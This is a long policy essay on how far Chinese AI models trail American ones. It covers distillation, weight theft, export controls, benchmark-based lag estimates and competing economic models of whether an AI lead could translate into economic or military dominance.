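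Distillation works best when the copy isn't much smaller than the original. On one set of competition maths problems, R1 scored 79.8%. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. A company that wants strong reasoning still has to train its model by trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

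The leading company can ban suspicious accounts, or keep its best models for itself and a few chosen customers. Withholding the models is more effective but has much greater drawbacks. The company loses revenue that would have paid for the next model, and its own country's firms and agencies wait longer for the current one.

A rival that stole a leading model's weights would close the gap almost overnight. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief gets the finished model without paying for the training or the failed experiments, but doesn't get the team that will build the next one. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Outsiders can hardly judge how likely theft is, because a victim may not notice it and has good reasons to keep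 quiet if it does. The defences resemble those of a weapons laboratory, with isolated networks, vetted staff and few people allowed near the weights. They would probably slow research at companies whose engineers are used to sharing code.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. So far this has helped the United States more than China. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but that the United States attracts the most talented. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Pay is probably one reason. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Washington could exclude Chinese researchers to prevent leaks, but that would send some of its best researchers to work for China.

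A follower that only copies can at best draw level with the leader. To overtake, it must make discoveries of its own. DeepSeek has invented well-known methods for saving memory and for training models to reason. A shortage of compute may even encourage risky experiments, because a failure wastes less when training runs are small. Still, most of the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from companies with a great deal of compute, which is needed to test whether an idea works at scale. So although the leader cannot forbid a rival's discoveries, it can slow them by limiting the rival's supply of chips.

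### How large the gap is

Most estimates measure how long ago the leader first matched the follower's current best score on some test. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

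A backward-looking gap, the time since the leader passed the follower's current score, can make the follower seem closer than it is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower that improved at OpenAI's pace would have needed about eight months to reach the frontier of May 2026. The two figures differ because scores rise in jumps. A new release can put the leader several points further ahead in a day without changing when it passed the follower's current score.

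Cyber skills deserve separate measurement because they bear directly on military power. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In the second, models tried to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. On one of these, a 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

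AISI warns that these results can't be generalised to other capabilities. They also can't be used to predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose cyber skills improved unusually sharply in April 2026. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the result for long attacks is based on only a few networks.

More recent evidence suggests that the cyber gap has not kept shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, whose cyber score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has grown since July.

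How far China appears to trail the United States in AI depends heavily on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, Axios reported, only ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which K3 did much worse than those models at offensive cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cautions that its estimate of K3's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

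CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, from cyber to mathematics, and found it about eight months behind. Companies can train their models to do well on public tests, but two of the nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

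| Source | Ability tested | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, many benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | General, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | Open-weight models | 7 |
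| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Four months is therefore probably the low end, and roughly six to eight months is a better guess. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger.

### Chips, electricity and export controls

The American lead in compute is much larger than the American lead in models. In May 2025 the United States had five times China's GPU cluster performance. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 6 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 11 times as high.

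Neither the United States nor China makes most of its best AI chips at home. American companies design them and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, while China's own chipmakers are still behind. But China generated roughly a third of the world's electricity in 2024, compared with about a seventh for the United States. That allows China to run less efficient chips in larger numbers if it can get enough of them, whereas a shortage of power could delay American data centres.

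The United States has tried to prevent that since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). It has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

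The effect of export controls is hard to isolate, since nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Critics can point out that China has stayed within about a year of the frontier, and supporters can respond that it has never caught up. Epoch AI thinks the gap in models has stayed fairly constant because the gap in compute has too. It doubts that the model gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while Chinese companies face export controls and limited production at home. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said the gap may be widening.

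Chinese companies can get around the export controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. They can also use Chinese chips, whose specifications are catching up with those of Western ones. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for these chips is unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. The controls cost American chipmakers sales and give China a stronger reason to improve its own chips, so they may slow China in the short term but help it catch up in the long term.

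### Equal models in unequal numbers

A country that matched the leader's best model could still be much weaker if it had fewer chips to run it on. Roughly,

copies running at once = compute for running models ÷ compute needed per copy

If American and Chinese models were equally good and efficient, and both countries used the same share of their compute to run them, the United States could run five copies of its models for every copy China ran.

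The benefit of running more copies of a model depends on the task. One copy can draft a battle plan, and a thousand more would improve it only a little. More copies help more when searching an enemy's software for flaws, because every attempt is another chance to find one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts find at least one flaw 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100), and 500 do so more than 99% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws.

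The ratio of chips is probably a better guide than model prices to America's advantage in the number of AI copies it could run. When AISI ran its long simulated attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a country with a fifth of its rival's budget could run DeepSeek's model 14 times as often as its rival ran Opus. But DeepSeek's model was weaker at these attacks, and prices include profit margins as well as the cost of computing. American companies also sell cheap models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than one of them, GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, which suggests that China has no great advantage in efficiency.

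### Catch-up when AI does the research

All the measurements so far come from a period when people directed most AI research. One of the main questions in Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) is whether catching up gets easier or harder once AI does that research itself. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems for the American government. Their essay describes eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate.

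The right policy on chips differs a good deal between these worlds. If China is racing, it looks roughly like this:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten export controls as far as they can be enforced, and guard model weights | Controls may buy time, but preparing cyber and biological defences matters more |
| AI levels off | Controls still slow China, but spreading American AI at home and abroad matters more | Controls help little and may backfire, so sell or give away safe American systems quickly |

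It also matters why catching up is easy. Export controls would be almost useless if China had good chips of its own, but Sullivan and Feldman think they could still slow China down if it relied on distillation or theft.

Some expect catching up to get harder because the leader has more compute. A company with more chips can run more and better AI researchers, so its lead could grow even if its rivals' share of the world's chips stayed the same. Epoch AI thinks the gains from this are not yet decisive but probably will be within a few years. If the leader's best model were more valuable as a researcher than as a product, the leader would also have less need to sell it, which would leave rivals with no recent model to distil. Segal expects smaller AI powers to suffer most, and thinks they will never catch up if self-improving AI keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, compute and capital.

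But followers would have automated researchers too, and AI may be particularly good at reconstructing someone else's discovery. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Copying a rival's training method is a much larger job, but it also starts from a public trace of something another team has already solved. AI that is good at hacking could also make it easier to steal model weights.

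How fast rivals catch up depends partly on what limits research. If good ideas are scarce, a follower can keep up by borrowing them, but if chips for experiments are scarce, borrowing helps less because the follower still has to test which ideas work. Most companies' research compute already goes to experiments, which favours the leader. The main exception is theft. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would contain almost six years of progress at the old pace, and a thief could take all of it by copying the model's weights. The stolen model would also speed up the thief's own research. However, a thief with a fifth of the leader's compute could run only a fifth as many AI researchers and experiments, and would probably start to fall behind again at once.

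## What AI could do to the size of national economies

At the rate the IMF expects for 2026, the American economy grows by about 1.4% in seven months, so a seven-month lead in AI is worth very little economically while growth stays normal. Such a lead could change the ranking of the world's economies only if AI made growth much faster, and did so in one country well before another. A few researchers think this could leave a single country producing nearly all of the world's output. Most economists estimate a far smaller effect, with AI adding between 1% and 15% to GDP over a decade.

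### Growth that speeds up with size

Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage every year, whatever its size, so the ratio between the sizes of two economies with the same growth rate stays constant. The American economy is about 1.54 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If both grew at 3% a year, it would still be about 1.54 times as large in 60 years.

Suppose instead that a larger economy grows faster. The simplest equation for this is

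dY/dt = aY^(1+φ)

where Y is output, a sets the general pace and φ measures how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate is aY^φ. If φ is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If φ is above zero, every increase in output raises the growth rate, which raises output again. With Y₀ for output at the start and g₀ for the growth rate at the start, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 − φg₀t)^(−1/φ)

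If φ = 0.5 and an economy of size 1 starts at 3% growth, an economy of size 0.65 starts at 3% × √0.65, or about 2.4%.

| Years from start | Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller economy | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 4.7% | 2.6 |
| 60 | 30% | 8.8% | 11.6 |

Nearly all the widening comes at the end, so a forecaster who watched only the first 20 years would see little of it. The result also depends heavily on φ, whose value nobody knows. With φ = 0.25, the ratio after 60 years is only 2.1. With φ = 0.5, the larger economy becomes infinite after 67 years, so the equation must fail before then.

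The model leaves out trade, the copying of technology, and shortages of energy or ores. It also gives both countries the same a, although China grows about two percentage points faster than the United States because it is poorer and still catching up. The result depends heavily on which economy is counted as larger. The economist Dean Baker points out that China's has been larger since 2016 at purchasing power parity (PPP). If the same calculation starts from the IMF's PPP figures for 2026, China pulls away instead, reaching about seven times America's size after 60 years. PPP is probably the better measure if growth depends on building robots and power stations at home, and market exchange rates are probably better if it depends on buying chips abroad.

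### Davidson's case that one country could outgrow the world

The fullest argument of this kind is Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

He expects growth to speed up because AGI, together with capable robots, would let a country buy labour. A rich country today can buy more machines, but not another hundred million workers. With AGI, it could turn output into chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. An earlier report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson, 2021), looks for precedents in the distant past. Over the last 10,000 years, the growth of world output has accelerated enormously, because more food supported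 more people, who had more ideas for raising output. For the last 150 years, however, income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate. The usual explanation is that richer people began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. AI and robots could restore this cycle of growth, because countries could use extra output to build more of them.

Davidson gives an example of two countries on the same accelerating growth path. The leader's GDP is 50% larger, which at 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead until economies double every two years (growth of about 40% a year), it will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times as large as the other country's and produce over 99% of their combined output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to cause any such acceleration, though he thinks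 physical capital could double about once a year soon after AGI arrives.

He then considers four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow as one unit, so growth would rise with the size of the trading bloc rather than the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to stop trading with everyone else without being outgrown. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

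Davidson thinks the United States alone might come to produce most of the world's output. He compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Since eight times the American share of 25% would exceed 100%, he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output, which he rounds to 70%. For China, the ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds of world output.

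The comparison is loose, because Davidson's 400 years begin more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution he refers to, and because a country with 1% of the world economy has far more room to multiply its share than one with 25%. Still, the United States would reach half of the world economy if its economy tripled relative to everyone else's, so it wouldn't need an eightfold rise. Tripling would take 11 years if it grew ten percentage points faster than the rest of the world, and 110 years if it grew one point faster.

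The next difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a breakdown of trade cuts output to a third everywhere, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. If the leader's economy then doubled every year, it would recover in 19 months. At today's growth rates recovery would take nearly 40 years, so his reply works only if explosive growth is already well under way. His assumption that output would fall equally everywhere is also doubtful. A leader that imports many components it cannot replace would lose more than its rivals, and might lose the majority share on which the plan depends. But the leader may not have to cut off trade abruptly. It could use the threat of doing so to win terms that preserve its lead, or it could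 withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson finds catch-up the most convincing objection. Followers can take machines apart and copy them, as Japan and China did with much Western technology in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies to make some of the most profitable sales in history. Those sales would be very hard to refuse, because AI that can design and plan is worth most where there are workers and factories to carry out the plans, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. For example, an American system might direct workers in a German factory to build a new kind of robot. The AI's owners might keep much of the profit, but the production would count towards German GDP and Germany would tax it. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

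Copying may be too slow for followers to keep up if people do it. If American technology advanced at 100 times the old pace, a foreign team that took a year to copy a machine would finish behind by what was once a century of progress. Delay is much less of a problem if followers have their own AI researchers or can rent the leader's. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from a small group that had seized power, or from an alliance that wants to exclude authoritarian states, as export controls on chips have already begun to do.

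The last objection is that breaking away sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can break away and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer that no one breaks away in the first place. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop half of its economy from leaving. I expect this to worry America's allies more than America, since the smaller members are the most likely to be left out next.

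### Energy and materials from space

A lead built on better technology should shrink once progress levels off. Davidson's argument about space describes how the leader might avoid this.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country able to collect the rest could raise its output by a factor of up to a billion, if it had enough raw materials. Suppose a country had 90% of world output when large-scale industry in space became possible, and took 90% of the energy and materials there. Its temporary lead would become permanent, because other countries would have only a tenth of those resources even after they matched its technology.

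Space might also help a country become dominant in the first place, but this is less clear. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, and its rivals would have strong reasons to resist if it tried to take more. It would do better if the first country to arrive could claim nearly everything, but Davidson leaves open whether it could. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars states from claiming territory in space, so this route might break rules that growth on Earth would not break. Expansion into space would come only after several other large changes, so it would not affect the ranking of powers in the next decade or two unless those changes come extraordinarily fast.

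### Why many economists expect modest gains

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, arrives at one of the lowest estimates by multiplying a few numbers. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper of the IMF, set his inputs beside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same method. The calculation is

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

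| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Both results follow if labour accounts for about 57% of costs. The two estimates differ tenfold because each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is larger, and these small differences multiply together. Acemoglu's figures also describe the AI of 2023 and 2024. If it became worthwhile to automate every task he counts as exposed, and nothing else changed, his estimated gain would rise from 0.7% to about 3%. The method leaves out new products and AI that speeds up research.

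Cerutti and colleagues extend this kind of estimate to the whole world. They assume a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for the others by exposure, the share of jobs that AI can affect, and by preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation:

country's gain = benchmark gain × access to AI × (its exposure × its preparedness) ÷ (benchmark's exposure × benchmark's preparedness)

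The United States scores 0.77 for AI preparedness and China 0.64. Weighted by each sector's share of GDP, exposure to AI is about 0.66 in the United States and 0.41 in China, where more people work in factories and fewer in offices. These differences make China's productivity gain about half of America's. The full model adds the effects on investment and trade, which narrow the gap.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
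|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

These effects would barely change the ranking. In the high case, China's GDP falls from 65% of America's to 63.8%. If China otherwise keeps growing two percentage points faster than America, this delays parity by 11 months. Even that may overstate the delay, because in the model AI makes American services such as health care and education cheaper and the dollar loses value. A price-adjusted fall of 1.8% against the yuan would cancel America's relative gain at market exchange rates. Cerutti and colleagues also note that measuring exposure by jobs may understate AI's effect on robots and machines, of which China has a great many.

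*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects nine larger estimates. Goldman Sachs expects AI to make world GDP 7% higher after ten years. Alonso and colleagues estimate a long-run gain of 4.7% to 19.5% for the United States, depending on whether AI replaces mostly skilled or unskilled workers. Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, estimate a gain of 20% to 45% after ten years. For comparison, the council puts the total effect of the information technology revolution at about 14% of American GDP.

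The next table shows how long American gains at the top of each range would delay parity with China, again with a two-point growth gap. One column assumes that China gains nothing. The other assumes that China gains about 65% as much as the United States, the same proportion as in the IMF model.

| Estimate | Gain in American GDP | Delay if China gains nothing | Delay if China gains 65% as much |
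|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.6% | 10 months | 3 months |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 5.4% | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 3.4 years | 14 months |
| Alonso and colleagues | 19.5% | 9 years | 3 years |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 45% | 19 years | 6 years |

AI would delay China's economic parity with the United States by much more than a decade only if its effect were several times that of the computer and the internet, or if that effect stayed almost entirely inside the United States. A permanent rise in the American growth rate would delay parity longer than these one-off gains. If AI added two percentage points a year to American growth and nothing to China's, China would never catch up.

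### What AI added in 2025 and 2026

So far AI has contributed to GDP mainly through spending on data centres and equipment. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Estevao (2026) reports in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter than a year before, while construction, manufacturing and other sectors sensitive to interest rates lagged.

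China's AI boom looks smaller. Yicai Global's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth*, an opinion piece, estimates that AI contributed about 0.3 percentage points to Chinese growth in 2025 counting investment and imports, or about 0.4 tracing purchases between industries. Its forecasts for 2026 are 0.3 by the first method and 0.4 to 0.5 by the second. China also benefits from other countries' AI spending. Its exports of AI-related products rose 37% in the first four months of the year, accounting for 44% of its export growth.

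The American and Chinese figures come from different methods, so the gap between them is only approximate. Investment figures also overstate the effect on GDP to the extent that a country imports the equipment. The council's 1.3% doesn't rule out the lowest of the long-term estimates, although the council suggests it does. Acemoglu estimates how much AI will save the firms that use it, and a country can build data centres for several years without finding out how large those savings are. The council's paper also has a political purpose, since it ends with a review of what President Trump is doing to keep America ahead.

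If AI spending stopped, the ranking could shift in China's favor. The IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 already include that spending. If the end of the boom permanently cut American growth by one percentage point and left China's unchanged, the growth gap would widen from two points to three, and China would reach parity around 2040 instead of 2048.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also doubts that growth will take off soon, but for a different reason. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his remark that people now have on their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

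His explanation is that production consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, so the scarcest one limits the total. In a simple version,

1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ task A + 1 ÷ task B + 1 ÷ task C + …

where each letter stands for the amount of that task done. If machines supply an unlimited amount of one task, its term drops to zero and the others remain. Output then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of spending that went on the task. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. Unlimited amounts of half of all tasks would double output, and unlimited amounts of 99% would multiply it by 100. Most of the benefit arrives when the last few tasks give way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accordingly argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak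 links.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published the bottleneck argument in 2019, but in their model growth can still become explosive if AI takes over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to estimate when that could happen. Using American data, they estimate that within a given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They also estimate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. This implies that most of the growth came from moving more tasks to machines, and only a little from better machines on the same tasks.

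The model projects growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. The numbers are preliminary. The researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in which year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

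Critics accept much of the reasoning but dispute the speed. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a personal blog post, says growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the whole disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. This is why economists can forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040 while the heads of AI companies expect a transformed economy.

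Davidson and Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Davidson assumes AI and robots that can do essentially all work, and the same condition produces explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. Most of the modest estimates leave this possibility out. The Council of Economic Advisers excludes AGI, and cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines that could do every human job would raise growth to 45% a year. The main dispute is therefore about how long some necessary work will still require people. The history of computers suggests it will be a long time, but history is weaker evidence than usual because no past technology was meant to replace people in every task. Investors don't seem to expect explosive growth either. If they did, real interest rates should already be rising, but *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de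 Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) finds little sign of this in current rates.

### How a lead in AI would become a lead in output

In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, the ranking of economies in 2050 depends on the same things as before. In the fast cases it depends on how long one country enjoys the faster growth before the other does. If both get the same boost, one after the other, then

extra advantage in GDP ≈ e^(lag in years × extra growth during the lag)

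Suppose American growth rises linearly from 2.4% in 2026 to either 13% or 30% in 2040, while China keeps its present two-percentage-point growth advantage from catch-up and gets the same boost from AI after a lag. If neither country got a boost from AI, China's GDP would be about 86% of America's in 2040.

| American growth in 2040 | China's GDP as % of America's: lag of 7 months | Lag of 5 years | No boost in China |
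|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81 | 56 | 41 |
| 30% | 73 | 28 | 12 |

If China's AI lagged seven months behind that of the United States, roughly the present gap between the two countries' models, its economy would still be closer in size to the American economy in 2040 than it is today, even in the faster case. With a lag of five years, its economy would fall far behind. The economic gap would keep widening after 2040 if growth continued to accelerate, as in Davidson's argument, and would close if growth levelled off.

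A lag of five years is much more likely to come from slow use of AI in factories, offices and ministries than from a gap between models. The United States could also be the country that lags. If China had the better models no more often than it does now but put AI to use five years before the United States did, its economy in 2040 would be about 1.3 times the size of America's in the 13% case and 2.7 times in the 30% case.

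## How quickly economies and armed forces put new technology to use

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but other navies made better use of it. British admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz warns that the United States could make Britain's mistake with AI.

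The same thing can happen in an economy. Roughly,

national gain = gain for a firm that uses the technology × share of output from such firms

If AI raises output by 10% in the leading country's firms that use it well, and those firms produce a fifth of the country's output, the country's total output rises by 2%. A follower whose models raise output by only 8% would gain 4% if firms producing half of its output used them.

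### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has built a theory of great-power competition on this difference. It concerns *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every industry. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*, that several advanced economies competed for the main breakthroughs in both industrial revolutions and the information revolution, but that the country that spread the new technology through its whole economy came out ahead. Ding attributes this largely to schools and training institutions that taught the necessary skills to many engineers, including those far from the centres of invention.

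Countries that invent a technology are often also quick to adopt it widely, because they have a head start and much of the know-how is hard to pass on in writing. But countries also borrow a great deal. Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), cites an estimate that more than 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

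The essay's main historical case is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. The Soviets launched the first satellite, and by 1970 they spent a larger share of national output on research and development than any other country. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Many scholars and policymakers concluded that it was becoming a technological giant.

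Soviet industry was much less advanced than Soviet science. One international comparison across nine fields of technology ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering innovations but last at spreading them through the economy. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency concluded that the average technology in use in every major branch of Soviet industry lagged behind that of the United States and Western Europe. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing, and the earlier forecasts looked far too high.

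Central planning harmed the Soviet economy in many ways, so slow adoption may have been as much a symptom of its problems as a cause. Despite slow adoption, the Soviet Union built a force of long-range nuclear missiles that rivalled America's. A country can evidently put technology to use quickly in a few military programmes while the rest of its economy lags. Ding (2023) told the Senate's intelligence committee that his argument was mainly about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

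### What the theory predicts for China

Ding thinks China now has a similar *diffusion deficit*, meaning that it is much better at innovating than at spreading new technology. The International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of digital technology ranked China 83rd, 67 places below the United States. Chinese businesses were also slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. Ding regards China's high-speed railways and mobile payments as exceptions.

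For AI, he counted the universities that could train ordinary AI engineers. A university qualified if it employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159. He also found too little technical exchange between Chinese universities and companies.

He concludes that China is much less likely to sustain its rise than one would expect from its patents, scientific papers and research spending. He thinks Washington should worry less about China overtaking it in technology and more about the risks of a "peaking power" whose economy slows for a long time. In December 2025, he was still arguing in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* that adoption matters more than invention.

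The university count is probably out of date. It predates ChatGPT, and a firm that rents a finished model needs fewer specialists than one that had to build its own in 2020. It also treats a university with one qualified researcher the same as one with hundreds. China has for years bought more industrial robots than any other country, though it also has far more factory workers. The IMF's index of AI preparedness supports Ding's ranking but suggests a smaller gap than his university count does.

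### Why some armed forces adopt and others don't

A company that ignores a useful technology loses customers, but an army may not discover its mistake until the next war. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*.

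The financial cost of adopting an innovation depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational difficulty is greatest when the innovation changes what a force regards as its main task, or lowers the status of its leading group, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Financial cost and organisational difficulty can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

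| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low financial cost | Spreads quickly, so being first brings little lasting advantage | Favours adaptable forces, and established powers may fall behind |
| High financial cost | Favours rich states | Very few states adopt it, and those that do keep their advantage for a long time |

Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a great deal of organisational change. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent at them. The Soviet navy tried for decades and failed. Railways, rifles and the telegraph, by contrast, reached every European country at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces rapidly, which gave it an advantage until other armies reorganised in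 the same way.

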